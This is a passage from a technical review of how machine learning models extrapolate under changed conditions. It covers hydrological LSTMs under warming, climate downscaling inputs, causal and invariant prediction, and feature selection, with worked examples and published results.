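The 2022 study mainly checked the direction of the response. When Wi and Steinschneider checked its size in the later study, the national network performed no better than the regional one. At 29 watersheds in the Great Lakes basin, its median loss was about 25%. The national network did not receive PET, but it received temperature, sunlight and vapour pressure, from which one can largely calculate PET.

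To find out why, the researchers compared pairs of watersheds with almost equal precipitation. A watershed 4 °C warmer than its pair had about 20% lower average flow, about 20% higher PET, and about 9% more sunlight. If a single watershed warms by 4 °C while its sunlight stays the same, Priestley–Taylor PET rises by only 9% to 14%. The national network seems to have attributed the whole difference between warm and cool places to temperature, including the part due to sunlight.

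The 531 watersheds extended the range of temperatures, but temperature and sunlight still mostly rose and fell together, with a median correlation of 0.85 between their daily values. In terms of the earlier example, the additional data covered more values of a and b but still contained few cases in which they differed.

The wider range did have other benefits. The national network's flows were closer in timing to those of the process-based models, which predicted more water would reach the rivers early in the year as snow gave way to rain. The national network's predictions were also more stable when the researchers updated the fixed descriptions of each watershed, such as its average temperature and dryness, to match the warmer climate. The same update made the regional networks predict increases in flow at 15% to 40% of sites, depending on the network and the PET method.

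### Is the warming test fair?

In the published *Response to Reviewers* by Wi and Steinschneider, the referee Daniel Klotz, who also works on deep learning in hydrology, objected that adding 4 °C to every day while leaving radiation, wind and precipitation unchanged produces weather that no watershed will ever have. A network trained on real weather can't be expected to handle such inputs correctly, so the test uses an implausible signal to judge whether the network's response is plausible.

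The regional test raised temperature but kept specific humidity fixed, so air at 10 °C and 80% relative humidity would have dropped to about 61% relative humidity at 14 °C. Drier air can take up more water, and the LSTM might have responded to this. The Priestley–Taylor formula accounts for dryness only through its radiation term, so some of the LSTM's additional loss could be reasonable. But dryness is probably not the main explanation, because Wi and Steinschneider raised vapour pressure along with minimum temperature in the national test, and that network lost even more water.

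Temperature and sunlight can also separate outside the test, because greenhouse warming can raise temperatures considerably with little change in incoming sunlight. A network that does not distinguish their effects could therefore make a similar error in a consistent climate projection. The size of the error would depend on how the other inputs changed.

The success of the network with the PET rule is harder to interpret, because Wi and Steinschneider judged plausibility by whether water loss responds to PET and also built a limit based on PET into this network. Its good result shows that the rule works as intended, but is weaker evidence that the network would be accurate in a real future climate.

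The authors called the revised paper a sensitivity analysis. A second *Response to Reviewers* by Wi and Steinschneider narrows another claim by changing what a standard LSTM "is not able" to predict to what it "did not" predict. They also dropped the suggestion that leaving PET out of the national network probably made little difference. They had reasoned that the network's other inputs already determined PET, but Klotz replied that a network does not necessarily learn everything it could in theory.

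*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite error when it ran physical checks on a flood-forecasting LSTM, using the model's published weights and an artificial watershed. One check warmed or cooled the air by 3 °C without changing precipitation. To pass, the change in flow had to be at least 0.1 times the change in potential evapotranspiration. The LSTM's flow always changed in the right direction, but it changed too little in three of five simulated weather records. In one reported example, the ratio was 0.088, compared with 0.20 for a simple reference model that conserves water exactly.

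The network responded more strongly when the researchers also updated its description of the local climate, which normally stays the same while the daily weather changes. This suggests that the network had learned to predict part of the effect of temperature from the description. If so, the understatement has the same cause as the prediction of 0.5 in the example where b rises and a does not.

Li and colleagues caution that the artificial watershed may lie far outside the network's training data, so a failed check does not always show that the network has learned the wrong physics. They also had to fill in some inputs that the test did not supply. Together with the Great Lakes study, their result suggests that correlated inputs make the size of a response unreliable but do not always bias it in the same direction. The error depends on how training divided the weight among the correlated inputs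 and on which inputs later change.

### Predicting local climate

The same problem affects downscaling, the estimation of local climate from coarse climate models. A statistical downscaling model learns how measurements at a weather station depend on large-scale variables such as air pressure, wind, temperature and humidity. The modeller then applies this relation to the same variables in a climate projection. The choice between specific and relative humidity can determine the projected trend.

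At an invented station, the air always saturates at 8 g/kg during the training period. Average daily rainfall is zero at 60% relative humidity and increases by 0.2 mm for each additional percentage point, so it is 4 mm at 80%. Because the saturation limit is constant during training, specific humidity predicts the rain equally well. Specific humidity is 4.8 g/kg at 60% relative humidity and 6.4 g/kg at 80%, so rainfall increases by 2.5 mm per g/kg.

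Suppose the air warms by 3 °C and stays at 80% relative humidity. By the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, the saturation limit rises to about 9.8 g/kg, so specific humidity rises to 7.84 g/kg. If rainfall at a given relative humidity is proportional to the saturation limit, the correct rainfall is 4.9 mm.

| Input | Rain before warming | Rain after 3 °C of warming | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative humidity | 4.0 mm | 4.0 mm | none |
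| Specific humidity | 4.0 mm | 7.6 mm | +90% |
| Both, standardised, with the smallest weights | 4.0 mm | 5.8 mm | +45% |
| Assumed true relation | 4.0 mm | 4.9 mm | +23% |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. The model that uses relative humidity does not account for the additional vapour in warmer storms, while the model that uses specific humidity treats that vapour as if it brought the air closer to saturation. The networks that Liu and O'Gorman tested erred in the same two directions. The model that uses both inputs gives an answer between the other two, which is also wrong here.

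At a real station, the saturation limit varies with the seasons, so the data contain some evidence about the separate effects of vapour and saturation. But the kinds of storm also change with the seasons, so a difference between January and July at the same relative humidity may reflect a change from broad weather fronts to thunderstorms as well as the additional vapour.

Temperature can be a misleading input for rainfall too. In many places, rainy summer days are cooler than dry ones because clouds block the sun and falling rain cools the air. A downscaling model that uses temperature as an input can learn that warm days are dry. If every day then becomes 3 °C warmer, the model projects less rain, even if the weather systems that bring rain have not changed.

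The height of a pressure level can cause the same false drying, though less obviously. Weather services often map the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its value at sea level. This height is usually greater in fair weather, so it helps predict dry days. But air expands as it warms, so 3 °C of warming throughout the lower half of the atmosphere raises the 500 hPa level by about 60 m everywhere, and the model may wrongly predict more dry days. Using differences in height between neighbouring places avoids this error, because uniform warming does not change them, and they still determine the large-scale winds.

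An input that does not reflect uniform warming can be the wrong choice for projecting local temperature. Winds from different directions bring mild or cold air, so a model can predict many day-to-day changes in temperature from pressure patterns alone. If greenhouse gases warm the air without changing those patterns, the model projects no warming. Adding the temperature of the large-scale air mass as an input lets the model project the warming, though the same input can make rainfall projections for the same station misleading.

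## Do causal inputs carry over better to new conditions?

A proxy misleads a model when it stops tracking the variable that drives the target, as temperature stopped tracking sunlight in the tests on river flow. One proposed remedy is to give the model only the direct causes of the target. In most tests on real data, however, models restricted to causes have lost more accuracy in new conditions than models that use every available input. The reasoning behind the remedy is valid, but these results suggest that it does not apply widely.

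### The argument from stable mechanisms

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The target Y equals g(X_S, ε), where X_S are its direct causes, g is a fixed function, and ε is random noise that is independent of those causes.
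2. The model receives every variable in X_S.
3. A new environment may change how any other variable arises, but it changes neither g nor the distribution of ε.
4. Therefore, the distribution of Y for given values of X_S is the same in every environment.

In other words, a new environment can bring covariate shift but no concept shift, as long as the inputs are the direct causes.

The premises do not guarantee the same for the effects of Y. For example, a doctor might predict an infection from a fever. If patients begin taking a drug that lowers fever, a normal temperature becomes weaker evidence of health, although exposure to the germ still causes infection at the same rate. An effect remains a reliable input only if the mechanism that produces it also stays the same in the new environment.

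Peters and colleagues warn that the conclusion may fail if the inputs are indirect causes or include only some of the direct ones. An omitted cause becomes part of the noise ε. The relation between the included causes and Y can then change, unless the omitted cause is independent of the included ones and has the same distribution in every condition.

### One cause and one effect

Suppose X₁ has variance 1, Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance s². X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. In training, s² is 0.25, so X₂ is the more precise guide to Y, and the best predictor is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. Its error is

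Y − (0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂) = 0.2(Y − X₁) − 0.8(X₂ − Y)

The two brackets are independent noise terms with variances 1 and s², so the mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64s². A predictor that uses only X₁ has a mean squared error of 1 for any s².

| New conditions | X₁ alone | Both inputs, trained weights | Both inputs, refitted to the new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (s² = 0.25) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
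| X₁ has variance 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| s² = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| s² = 25 | 1 | 16.04 | 0.96 |

The causal predictor is better only when s² exceeds 1.5, six times its training value. Below that point, discarding X₂ makes predictions worse even though the relation between X₂ and Y has changed.

The argument for using X₁ alone is about worst-case error. A predictor that puts weight w on X₂ and 1 − w on X₁ has an error of (1 − w)² + w²s². If s² can be arbitrarily large, this error has no upper limit unless w is zero. But if the modeller knows that s² will never exceed 4, a weight of 0.2 minimizes the worst-case error, which is then 0.8. Even a cautious modeller should therefore keep some weight on the effect if they know a limit on how much it can change.

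### Searching for invariant relations

A modeller who doesn't know the causes can look for them by comparing environments. Peters and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this, called invariant causal prediction (ICP):

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether a linear regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in every environment.
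2. Keep every subset that passes the test.
3. Return the inputs that all the kept subsets have in common.

One version of the test fits the regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals between environments.

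If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the probability that ICP returns only direct causes is at least 95%. This is because the full set of direct causes is invariant, so it passes its test with at least 95% probability. When it passes, every input ICP returns is a direct cause, because ICP returns only the inputs common to all the subsets that pass.

Suppose the example above has a second environment in which X₁ has variance 4 and s² is 1. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. X₂ alone fails because its residual variance rises from 0.22 to 0.83. The pair fails because the best weight on X₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Only X₁ passes, with a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in both environments, so with enough data ICP returns X₁.

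If only s² differed between the environments, Y would have the same distribution in both, so the empty subset would pass and ICP would return nothing. ICP also returns nothing, with high probability, when there is only one environment. This fits the algorithm's purpose, which is to avoid naming false causes, but an empty answer is no use for prediction. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 25 inputs have more than 33 million subsets.

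Selecting individual inputs makes little sense for images, where no single pixel causes the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns a feature map φ and a predictor w that acts on its output. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) restates the method as minimising the total error over the training environments, subject to the condition that w is the best predictor on top of φ in each environment separately. In the example, φ = X₁ satisfies this condition because the best coefficient is 1 in every environment. A φ that keeps both inputs violates it because the best weights differ between environments.

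The condition is hard to enforce where there are few data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a particular classification model, that a solution can come very close to satisfying the condition and still fail in a distant environment. This solution makes the same predictions as the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, but predicts like an ordinarily trained model on all other inputs. If the new environment is far enough from the training ones, most of its inputs are of this second kind, so IRM can lose its advantage over ordinary training when the model has to extrapolate.

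*Anchor regression* (2018) describes a compromise between ordinary regression and full protection. It uses a variable called an anchor, such as the time period or the experimental batch, which influences the data from outside. Let r be the prediction error and r_A the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. The method minimises

E[(r − r_A)²] + γE[r_A²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts a heavier penalty on errors that vary with the anchor, which protects against larger shifts of the kind the anchor produces. The modeller chooses γ based on how large a shift they expect, much as the limit of 4 on s² determined the weight on X₂.

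### Sixteen real prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether causal inputs carry over better to new conditions. They used 16 classification tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. In each task, they trained models in some environments and tested them in another. For example, they predicted whether employed adults in New England earn at least $56,000 using models trained on other parts of the United States. They also predicted voting in the South using models trained on other regions, and unemployment among people without a high-school diploma using models trained on people with more education.

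Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader "arguably causal" group added inputs whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or may run both ways. Where possible, they also identified anti-causal inputs, which are effects of the target.

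The diabetes task has 25 inputs. Four counted as causal: education, sex, marital status, and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal group had 17 inputs, which included those four as well as others such as body mass index and diet. Six inputs, such as high blood pressure and past strokes, counted as anti-causal.

The main comparison involved about 42,000 trained models, which the researchers tuned using only data from the training environments.

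| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Were models with all inputs the most accurate in the new environment, within the margin of error? | yes, in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Did they lose significantly less accuracy there than models with causal inputs? | yes, in 7 of 16 |
| Did models with causal inputs do little more than predict the commonest outcome? | yes, in 7 of 16 |
| Did adding effects of the target to the causes improve accuracy in the new environment? | yes, in 5 of 5 |
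| Did IRM and similar methods improve on standard models with arguably causal inputs? | no, in 8 of 8 |

The gap between the best and worst accuracy in the new environment varied widely across tasks. It was only about one percentage point in the diabetes task, even counting a model that gives everyone the same prediction, and about twenty points in the income task.

Some of the comparisons put the causal models at a disadvantage. For predicting deaths in hospital, the causal group contained 5 of 7,491 inputs, so these models lacked most of the available information in any environment. The arguably causal group is a fairer test because it omits less. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models using this group lost an amount of accuracy in the new environment that was indistinguishable from the loss with all inputs, so removing the other inputs brought no visible gain in stability to offset the lost information.

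Automatic searches for causes did no better than expert labels. ICP selected at least one feature as a cause in only 1 of the 6 tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm, PC, which infers causes from patterns of statistical independence, did so in 4 of 14. In the unemployment task, PC selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause of it.

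### Why the causes did worse

Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's premises rarely hold in data of this kind, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They also note that social scientists seldom expect causal relations to be universal. For example, smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks in which causal inputs had done worst. Many inputs labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest concept shifts between environments, while many inputs without that label had hardly any. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables influenced both the inputs and the target.

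Wrong labels are probably the weaker explanation. Nastl and Hardt repeated their tests with single inputs removed from the causal group or added to the arguably causal one, and also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each task. Almost none of these selections beat the full set of inputs. The exception was a task that involved predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where some models improved when the skill being tested was left out of their inputs. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not support causal selection. However, these checks would not detect several wrong labels at once.

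Relabelling the inputs cannot supply an unmeasured cause. In the example with X₁ and X₂, suppose such a cause raises every Y value by 2 in the new environment, while s² stays at 0.25. The predictor that uses only X₁ misses the whole increase, and its error rises from 1 to 5. X₂ rises with Y, so the predictor that uses both inputs misses only a fifth of the increase, and its error rises from 0.2 to 0.36. Including an effect as an input can therefore reduce the error that results from changes in unmeasured causes, which may be why adding effects helped in all five tasks where they were available.

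Machlanski and colleagues also point out that small shifts may not be enough to remove the advantage of non-causal inputs. They illustrate the opposite case with simulated data in which

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal input, r contains the other inputs, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1, the regression with all inputs is more accurate. If s becomes −1, the regression with x alone is more accurate. When r is unrelated to x and averages zero, the changeover comes at s = 0.5, so the contribution of r has to shrink by more than half before it is better to leave r out. The formula treats r exactly like a cause whose influence changes. The simulation therefore shows the value of stable inputs, whether or not they are causes.

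In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, using all inputs was best unless the shift was strong and affected only variables caused by the target. A hypothetical case in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) fits this pattern. A model of lung-cancer risk without causal constraints had lower error than a constrained model on data like its training data, but higher error when the correlations among its inputs changed.

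Part of the disagreement is about aims. The theory identifies the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs, whereas each of the 16 tasks measures accuracy in one environment that actually occurred. A predictor can have the smallest worst-case error and still predict poorly in a particular environment, as X₁ does whenever s² is below 1.5. Someone who expects moderate change and cares about average accuracy has little reason to discard stable effects. There is better reason to discard them when extreme change can't be ruled out and one very large error would be a disaster.

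Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for why ordinary models succeed. If environments differ only in how often each combination of inputs occurs, the best prediction for each combination is the same everywhere, so a model that is nearly optimal in one environment is nearly optimal in all of them. This explanation assumes that the combinations in the new environment also occur in training. New England probably has few kinds of worker that the rest of the country lacks. The 16 tasks are therefore good evidence about changes of population but much weaker evidence about extrapolation.

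### Benchmarks of invariance methods

Comparisons on images have had similar results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a suite of seven image datasets called DomainBed and compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, with eight alternatives under identical conditions. None of the alternatives did better overall. A method's score also depends on how its users tune it. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in unseen environments when the researchers tuned it on data from the training environments, 63.8% when they tuned it by leaving out one training environment at a time, and 68.9% when they tuned it on the test environment itself.

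*ERM++* (2023) reports that better tuning of ordinary training, including its length and starting weights, improved results by over 5% on five datasets and outperformed every competing method on DomainBed. But these datasets may rarely require invariance. According to *Spawrious* (2023), only one DomainBed dataset, made up of coloured handwritten digits, has a deliberate false cue that changes between training and testing. The others contain new styles or places, where discarding unstable inputs would not obviously help.

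Invariance methods do better than ordinary training when researchers deliberately add a strong false cue to the data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes such tests on medical data. The invariance methods had a significant advantage only when the false cue was extremely strong and then reversed. In that case, models trained the ordinary way relied on the cue completely and did worse than chance, but the invariance methods were still far less accurate than an ideal model that ignored the cue.

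The optimisation procedure can also matter as much as the principle. In a simulated regression task in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), an ordinarily trained model had an error of 0.16 in training and 1.37 in the new environment, while a predictor given the correct invariant inputs had an error of 0.46 in both. One way of solving the IRM problem gave an error of 0.62 in the new environment, and another gave 1.00 in both. On a matching classification task, the second method had an error of 0.69 in both, the same as a model that always predicts 50%. A model that ignores its inputs is perfectly invariant, so stable accuracy alone does not show that a method has worked.

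### Causal knowledge as a guide

Recent work suggests that causal knowledge is more useful for narrowing the choice of inputs than for settling it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a modeller who has plenty of old data and a few labelled cases from the new environment. In its skin cancer example, one group of symptoms is known to differ between the two populations, and another may or may not. The modeller can fit one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the doubtful symptoms, then use the new cases to choose between them.

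For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how many new labelled cases are needed to match the best candidate. The number depends on the gap in new-environment error between the best candidate and its nearest rival. With M candidates and n new labelled cases, a careful procedure can match the best candidate if the gap is larger than about log(M)/n. If the gap is smaller, no procedure can reliably do so. Simple cross-validation may need a gap of the order of 1/√n. Ignoring constants, with 100 labelled cases the careful procedure could detect a gap of about 0.01, while simple cross-validation may need a gap of about 0.1.

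In the example with X₁ and X₂, the two predictors' errors differ by about 15 when s² is 25, so very few new labeled cases would show that X₂ has become unreliable. Near s² = 1.5, choosing between the predictors would take many cases, but the choice would hardly matter. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the shift is large, which is also when a few labeled cases are enough to apply it.

Causal structure can also guide how inputs are built without ruling any out. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features using an approximate causal graph. On American census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when the researchers moved them from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than the raw inputs.

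The percentage of performance retained favours models that make cautious predictions, since a model that always predicts the most common outcome may retain nearly all of its performance. The comparison with raw inputs is more informative because it shows that constructed features can make transfer worse. This finding does not contradict Nastl and Hardt, who tested the effect of removing inputs.

Restricting a model to causally selected inputs does not always reduce its accuracy much. On one hospital dataset in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), a pretrained model predicted length of stay with an R² of 0.761 from all inputs and 0.745 from 21 selected ones. These figures don't show whether the model with fewer inputs would keep its accuracy under new conditions.

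### Causes and the shape of the response

Even a complete and correct list of causes does not specify how the target responds to input values absent from the training data. For example, length and gravity are the direct causes of a pendulum's period, but timings from Earth cannot determine the exponent of gravity.

ICP avoids this difficulty by assuming that the relation is linear, which determines its shape everywhere. Without an assumption of this kind, the impossibility results described earlier apply to causal inputs too. The guarantees in later work have a similar limit. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves that a causal predictor is optimal for values of the causal factors within the support of the training data. Kostin and colleagues require the new inputs to be similar enough to the old ones that errors in the old environment are informative about errors in the new one.

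A causal predictor can fail even when it uses the right input. In the example with X₁ and X₂, suppose the average of Y equals X₁ up to X₁ = 3 and stays at 3 for all higher values. Because X₁ has variance 1, only about one training case in 740 lies above 3, and the data look linear. In new cases with X₁ = 6, the mechanism is the same as in training and X₁ is still the only cause of Y. But the causal predictor gives 6 where the true average is 3, and its mean squared error is 10. The predictor that uses both inputs gives 3.6 on average and has an error of 0.56, because X₂ is a measurement of Y itself and so reflects the levelling off that the model did not learn. This correction works only while X₂ responds to Y as it did in training.

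## Is it safer to use fewer inputs or more?

Most modellers choose inputs without a causal graph, using a statistical procedure to discard those that don't seem to help. The evidence only partly supports the common view that fewer inputs are safer because they leave a model fewer ways to go wrong. The number of inputs matters less than whether the discarded ones drive the target and whether the model can extrapolate from the remaining ones in the form it receives them.

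### Standard feature selection

Filters score each input separately, for example by its correlation with the target, and keep the highest scorers. Wrappers train the model on many different subsets of the inputs and keep the subset with the lowest error on held-out data. Other methods select inputs during fitting. The best known is the lasso, a linear regression that minimises

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

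where n is the number of training cases and the modeller chooses the penalty λ. If the inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso moves every ordinary regression weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and a weight of 0.05 becomes zero, which removes that input.

All three approaches judge an input by how much it helps on data like the training data, so they would all discard gravity from the pendulum timings on Earth. Because gravity is constant in those data, it has no correlation with the period, does not lower the held-out error, and would add to the lasso's penalty without improving the fit. Many modellers delete constant columns even earlier. In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023) removed every column with fewer than five distinct values before they began.

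Feature selection can also keep a proxy instead of the variable that drives the target. If measurements of the driver are noisy and the proxy closely follows the driver's true value, the proxy will correlate more strongly with the target than the measured driver does, so a correlation filter that keeps only one of the two will keep the proxy.

Standard selection can still work when the model is rigid. In their test on planets' orbital periods, Aguilar and colleagues fitted linear regressions to nine sets of inputs. Ranking the sets by error on nearby planets gives the same order as ranking them by error on distant ones. With sparse regression, which can add curved terms, the two rankings no longer match. The set with the third-lowest error on nearby planets (5.3%) had an error of over 9,999% on distant ones.

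### Coverage and convex hulls

The main argument for fewer inputs is that data become sparse as dimensions are added. Suppose a model has 1,000 training cases with independent inputs, and new cases come from the same distribution. A new value of one input falls within the range of its 1,000 training values with probability 999/1,001. The probability that all inputs do so is about 98% with 10 inputs, 82% with 100, and 14% with 1,000. With 1,000 inputs, most new cases therefore fall outside the training range of at least one input, even though the distribution has not changed.

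The convex hull is a stricter boundary. A case lies outside it if some weighted sum of the inputs is larger for that case than for every training case, and extra inputs add more weighted sums where this can happen. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation only if the new case is inside the hull. They cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. At d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion.

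Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues passed ImageNet photographs through a trained image-recognition network, which describes each photograph by 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and checked how many of 100,000 test images were inside the hull of a million training images. The share inside was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation in a 64-dimensional feature space.

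When there are more inputs than training cases, checking whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data becomes useless. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the hull is then flat, like a triangle in a three-dimensional room, so a new point will almost never lie within the hull.

In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, extrapolation depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, not simply on the number of columns. A new column that is a weighted sum of the others therefore doesn't change this dimension, but a curved function of an existing column does, even though it adds no new measurement.

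### Why leaving the hull is a poor warning

Image classifiers work well on test images even though nearly all of these images lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether test data fall inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that models must extrapolate beyond the hull when data have high intrinsic dimension, even if training and test data share a distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its boundary.

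The sine experiment described earlier gives a simpler counterexample. The points (sin x, cos x) all lie on a circle, and no point on a circle is inside the hull of other points on it, so every new case is outside the hull unless it coincides with a training case. Yet the network with these inputs had an error of only 0.3%, both in the training range and beyond it. The points (x, x²) have the same property because they lie on a parabola. Adding x² to a regression on x therefore puts every new case outside the hull, even in the middle of the training range.

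A model can also be wrong about a case inside the training range. The Moon pendulum was well within that range when length was the only input, but the model predicted less than half the true value. Removing an input can bring a new case inside the convex hull of the training data but can never push one out, so using fewer inputs makes new cases look more familiar whether or not the model can predict them.

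Methods that compress many inputs into a few can have the same effect. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods of this kind to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner is outside the convex hull of the others, but many appeared surrounded by their neighbours in the resulting two-dimensional pictures.

This evidence shows that a model can do well just outside the hull, but not that it will do well farther away. *Over-parameterization* describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant yet limited, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images. That differs from testing a model at a gravity of 1.62 m/s² when every training value was 9.81. A yes-or-no check of whether a case lies inside the hull discards information about how far the case is from the data and in which direction.

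### How much data do extra inputs need?

Aguilar and colleagues measured how much extra inputs worsen a network's predictions on an artificial periodic benchmark. The benchmark has d inputs, each with a period of 2π, and the network receives the sine and cosine of each. The test cases are one full period beyond the training data. Because this encoding matches the periodicity exactly, any remaining error comes from the network or from too little data.

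In the hardest version, the target is proportional to the product of all d sines. The table gives R² beyond the training range, averaged over 100 training runs, with the number of training points in brackets. A negative R² means the model's predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

| Inputs | 3^d points | 4^d points | 5^d points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.78 (81) | 0.66 (256) | 0.99 (625) |
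| 6 | −0.79 (729) | 0.70 (4,096) | 0.99 (15,625) |
| 8 | −0.67 (6,561) | 0.86 (65,536) | not tested |

Aguilar and colleagues put the critical number of points at about 4^d. That would be 16 points for two inputs and about a million for ten, though they tested neither case. The table suggests that the network begins to succeed at 4^d points, but that good accuracy requires closer to 5^d, or almost ten million points for ten inputs.

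The requirement is this severe only because every input interacts with every other. When the target was a sum of products that each left out at least one input, 4^d points gave an R² of at least 0.97 in every case. In a further test with 12 inputs and a target that was almost a plain sum of sines, the network needed only 4,096 points to reduce its error to about 6% of the target's standard deviation, whereas the 4^d rule gives 17 million. Using many inputs is therefore practical if their effects are mostly additive.

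A shortage of data is also easy to notice. In each row of the table, R² was almost the same on new cases inside the training range as on cases beyond it, so ordinary held-out data would have revealed the problem. Such data often fail to reveal that an input has the wrong form.

### What an omitted input costs

More training data can reduce the error from an irrelevant input but not from a missing one. Take a linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised inputs and noise of standard deviation 1. With 100 training cases, an irrelevant input typically receives a weight of about 0.1 by chance. If new conditions move that input by 10 standard deviations, the prediction is off by about 1. With 10,000 cases, the weight falls to about 0.01 and the error to about 0.1. If the modeller instead omits an input whose true weight is 1, the same shift in that input causes an error of 10, however many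 cases there are.

Irrelevant inputs can still make extrapolation less accurate when there are many of them and little data. With 100 cases and 25 irrelevant inputs that all shift by 10 standard deviations, the chance errors combine to about 5.

The planet data show the difference because Kepler's third law uses only two inputs, the planet's distance and the star's mass. The table gives the errors of linear regressions on the logarithms of various inputs.

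| Inputs | Error on nearby planets | Error on distant planets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 16.4% | 21.2% |
| Distance, star's temperature | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Distance, star's radius | 8.4% | 16.3% |
| Distance, star's mass | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| All four | 4.3% | 4.4% |

Leaving out the star's mass raised the error on distant planets by more than 17 percentage points, while adding two inputs not needed to apply the law raised it by only 0.6 points. The training set was large enough that chance correlations could not give the extra inputs much weight.

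Heavier stars tend to be larger and hotter, so radius and temperature can partly substitute for a missing mass. Including the radius roughly halved the error on nearby planets but reduced it by less than a quarter on distant ones. Testing only on nearby planets would have suggested a much larger improvement on distant ones.

### Keeping an input in the wrong form

Including an input that drives the target helps only if the model can extrapolate that input's effect. In another version of the periodic benchmark, the target was 0.65 times the average of four sines plus 0.35 times their product. Aguilar and colleagues transformed only some of the four inputs, giving the network their sine and cosine. This was worse than transforming none of them. But always predicting the mean would have given an error of 0.246, so the network with no transformed inputs had failed too.

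The last column below, calculated from the formula for the target, gives the error the best possible predictor would have had if the modeller had left out the untransformed inputs. This error is the same inside and outside the training range.

| Inputs given as sine and cosine | Others kept raw, error in range | Others kept raw, error beyond range | Others left out (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
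| 0 | 0.019 | 0.353 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.217 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.599 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.535 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 | – |

Leaving out the raw inputs would have cut the error beyond the training range by at least half in all three partial cases. Within the training range, it would have made the error roughly eight to fourteen times as large, so choosing inputs by cross-validation would have meant keeping them. All four inputs affect the target, but dropping one is better here than leaving it raw because the network cannot extrapolate its effect. Transforming the input correctly is far better than either.

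### Simple formulas in materials science

Muckley and colleagues compared short formulas with models that used every input, on nine scientific datasets. Six concerned materials or molecules, and the others concerned fish, abalone and aerofoil noise. The datasets had 5 to 101 columns.

To build a formula, the researchers raised the original inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five randomly chosen results together. They repeated this 500,000 times and kept the product with the highest squared correlation with the target in a validation set. They then fitted a linear regression with that product as its only input, and compared it with a random forest and a neural network that both used default settings and all the original inputs.

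For the extrapolation test, an algorithm grouped similar cases into clusters, and each cluster went entirely to training, validation or testing. The errors below are medians, divided by the standard deviation of the target in the test set, so a model that always predicts the test set's mean would score 1.

| Test cases | Linear, one constructed input | Forest or network, all inputs | Share of comparisons won by the linear model |
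|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| From new clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

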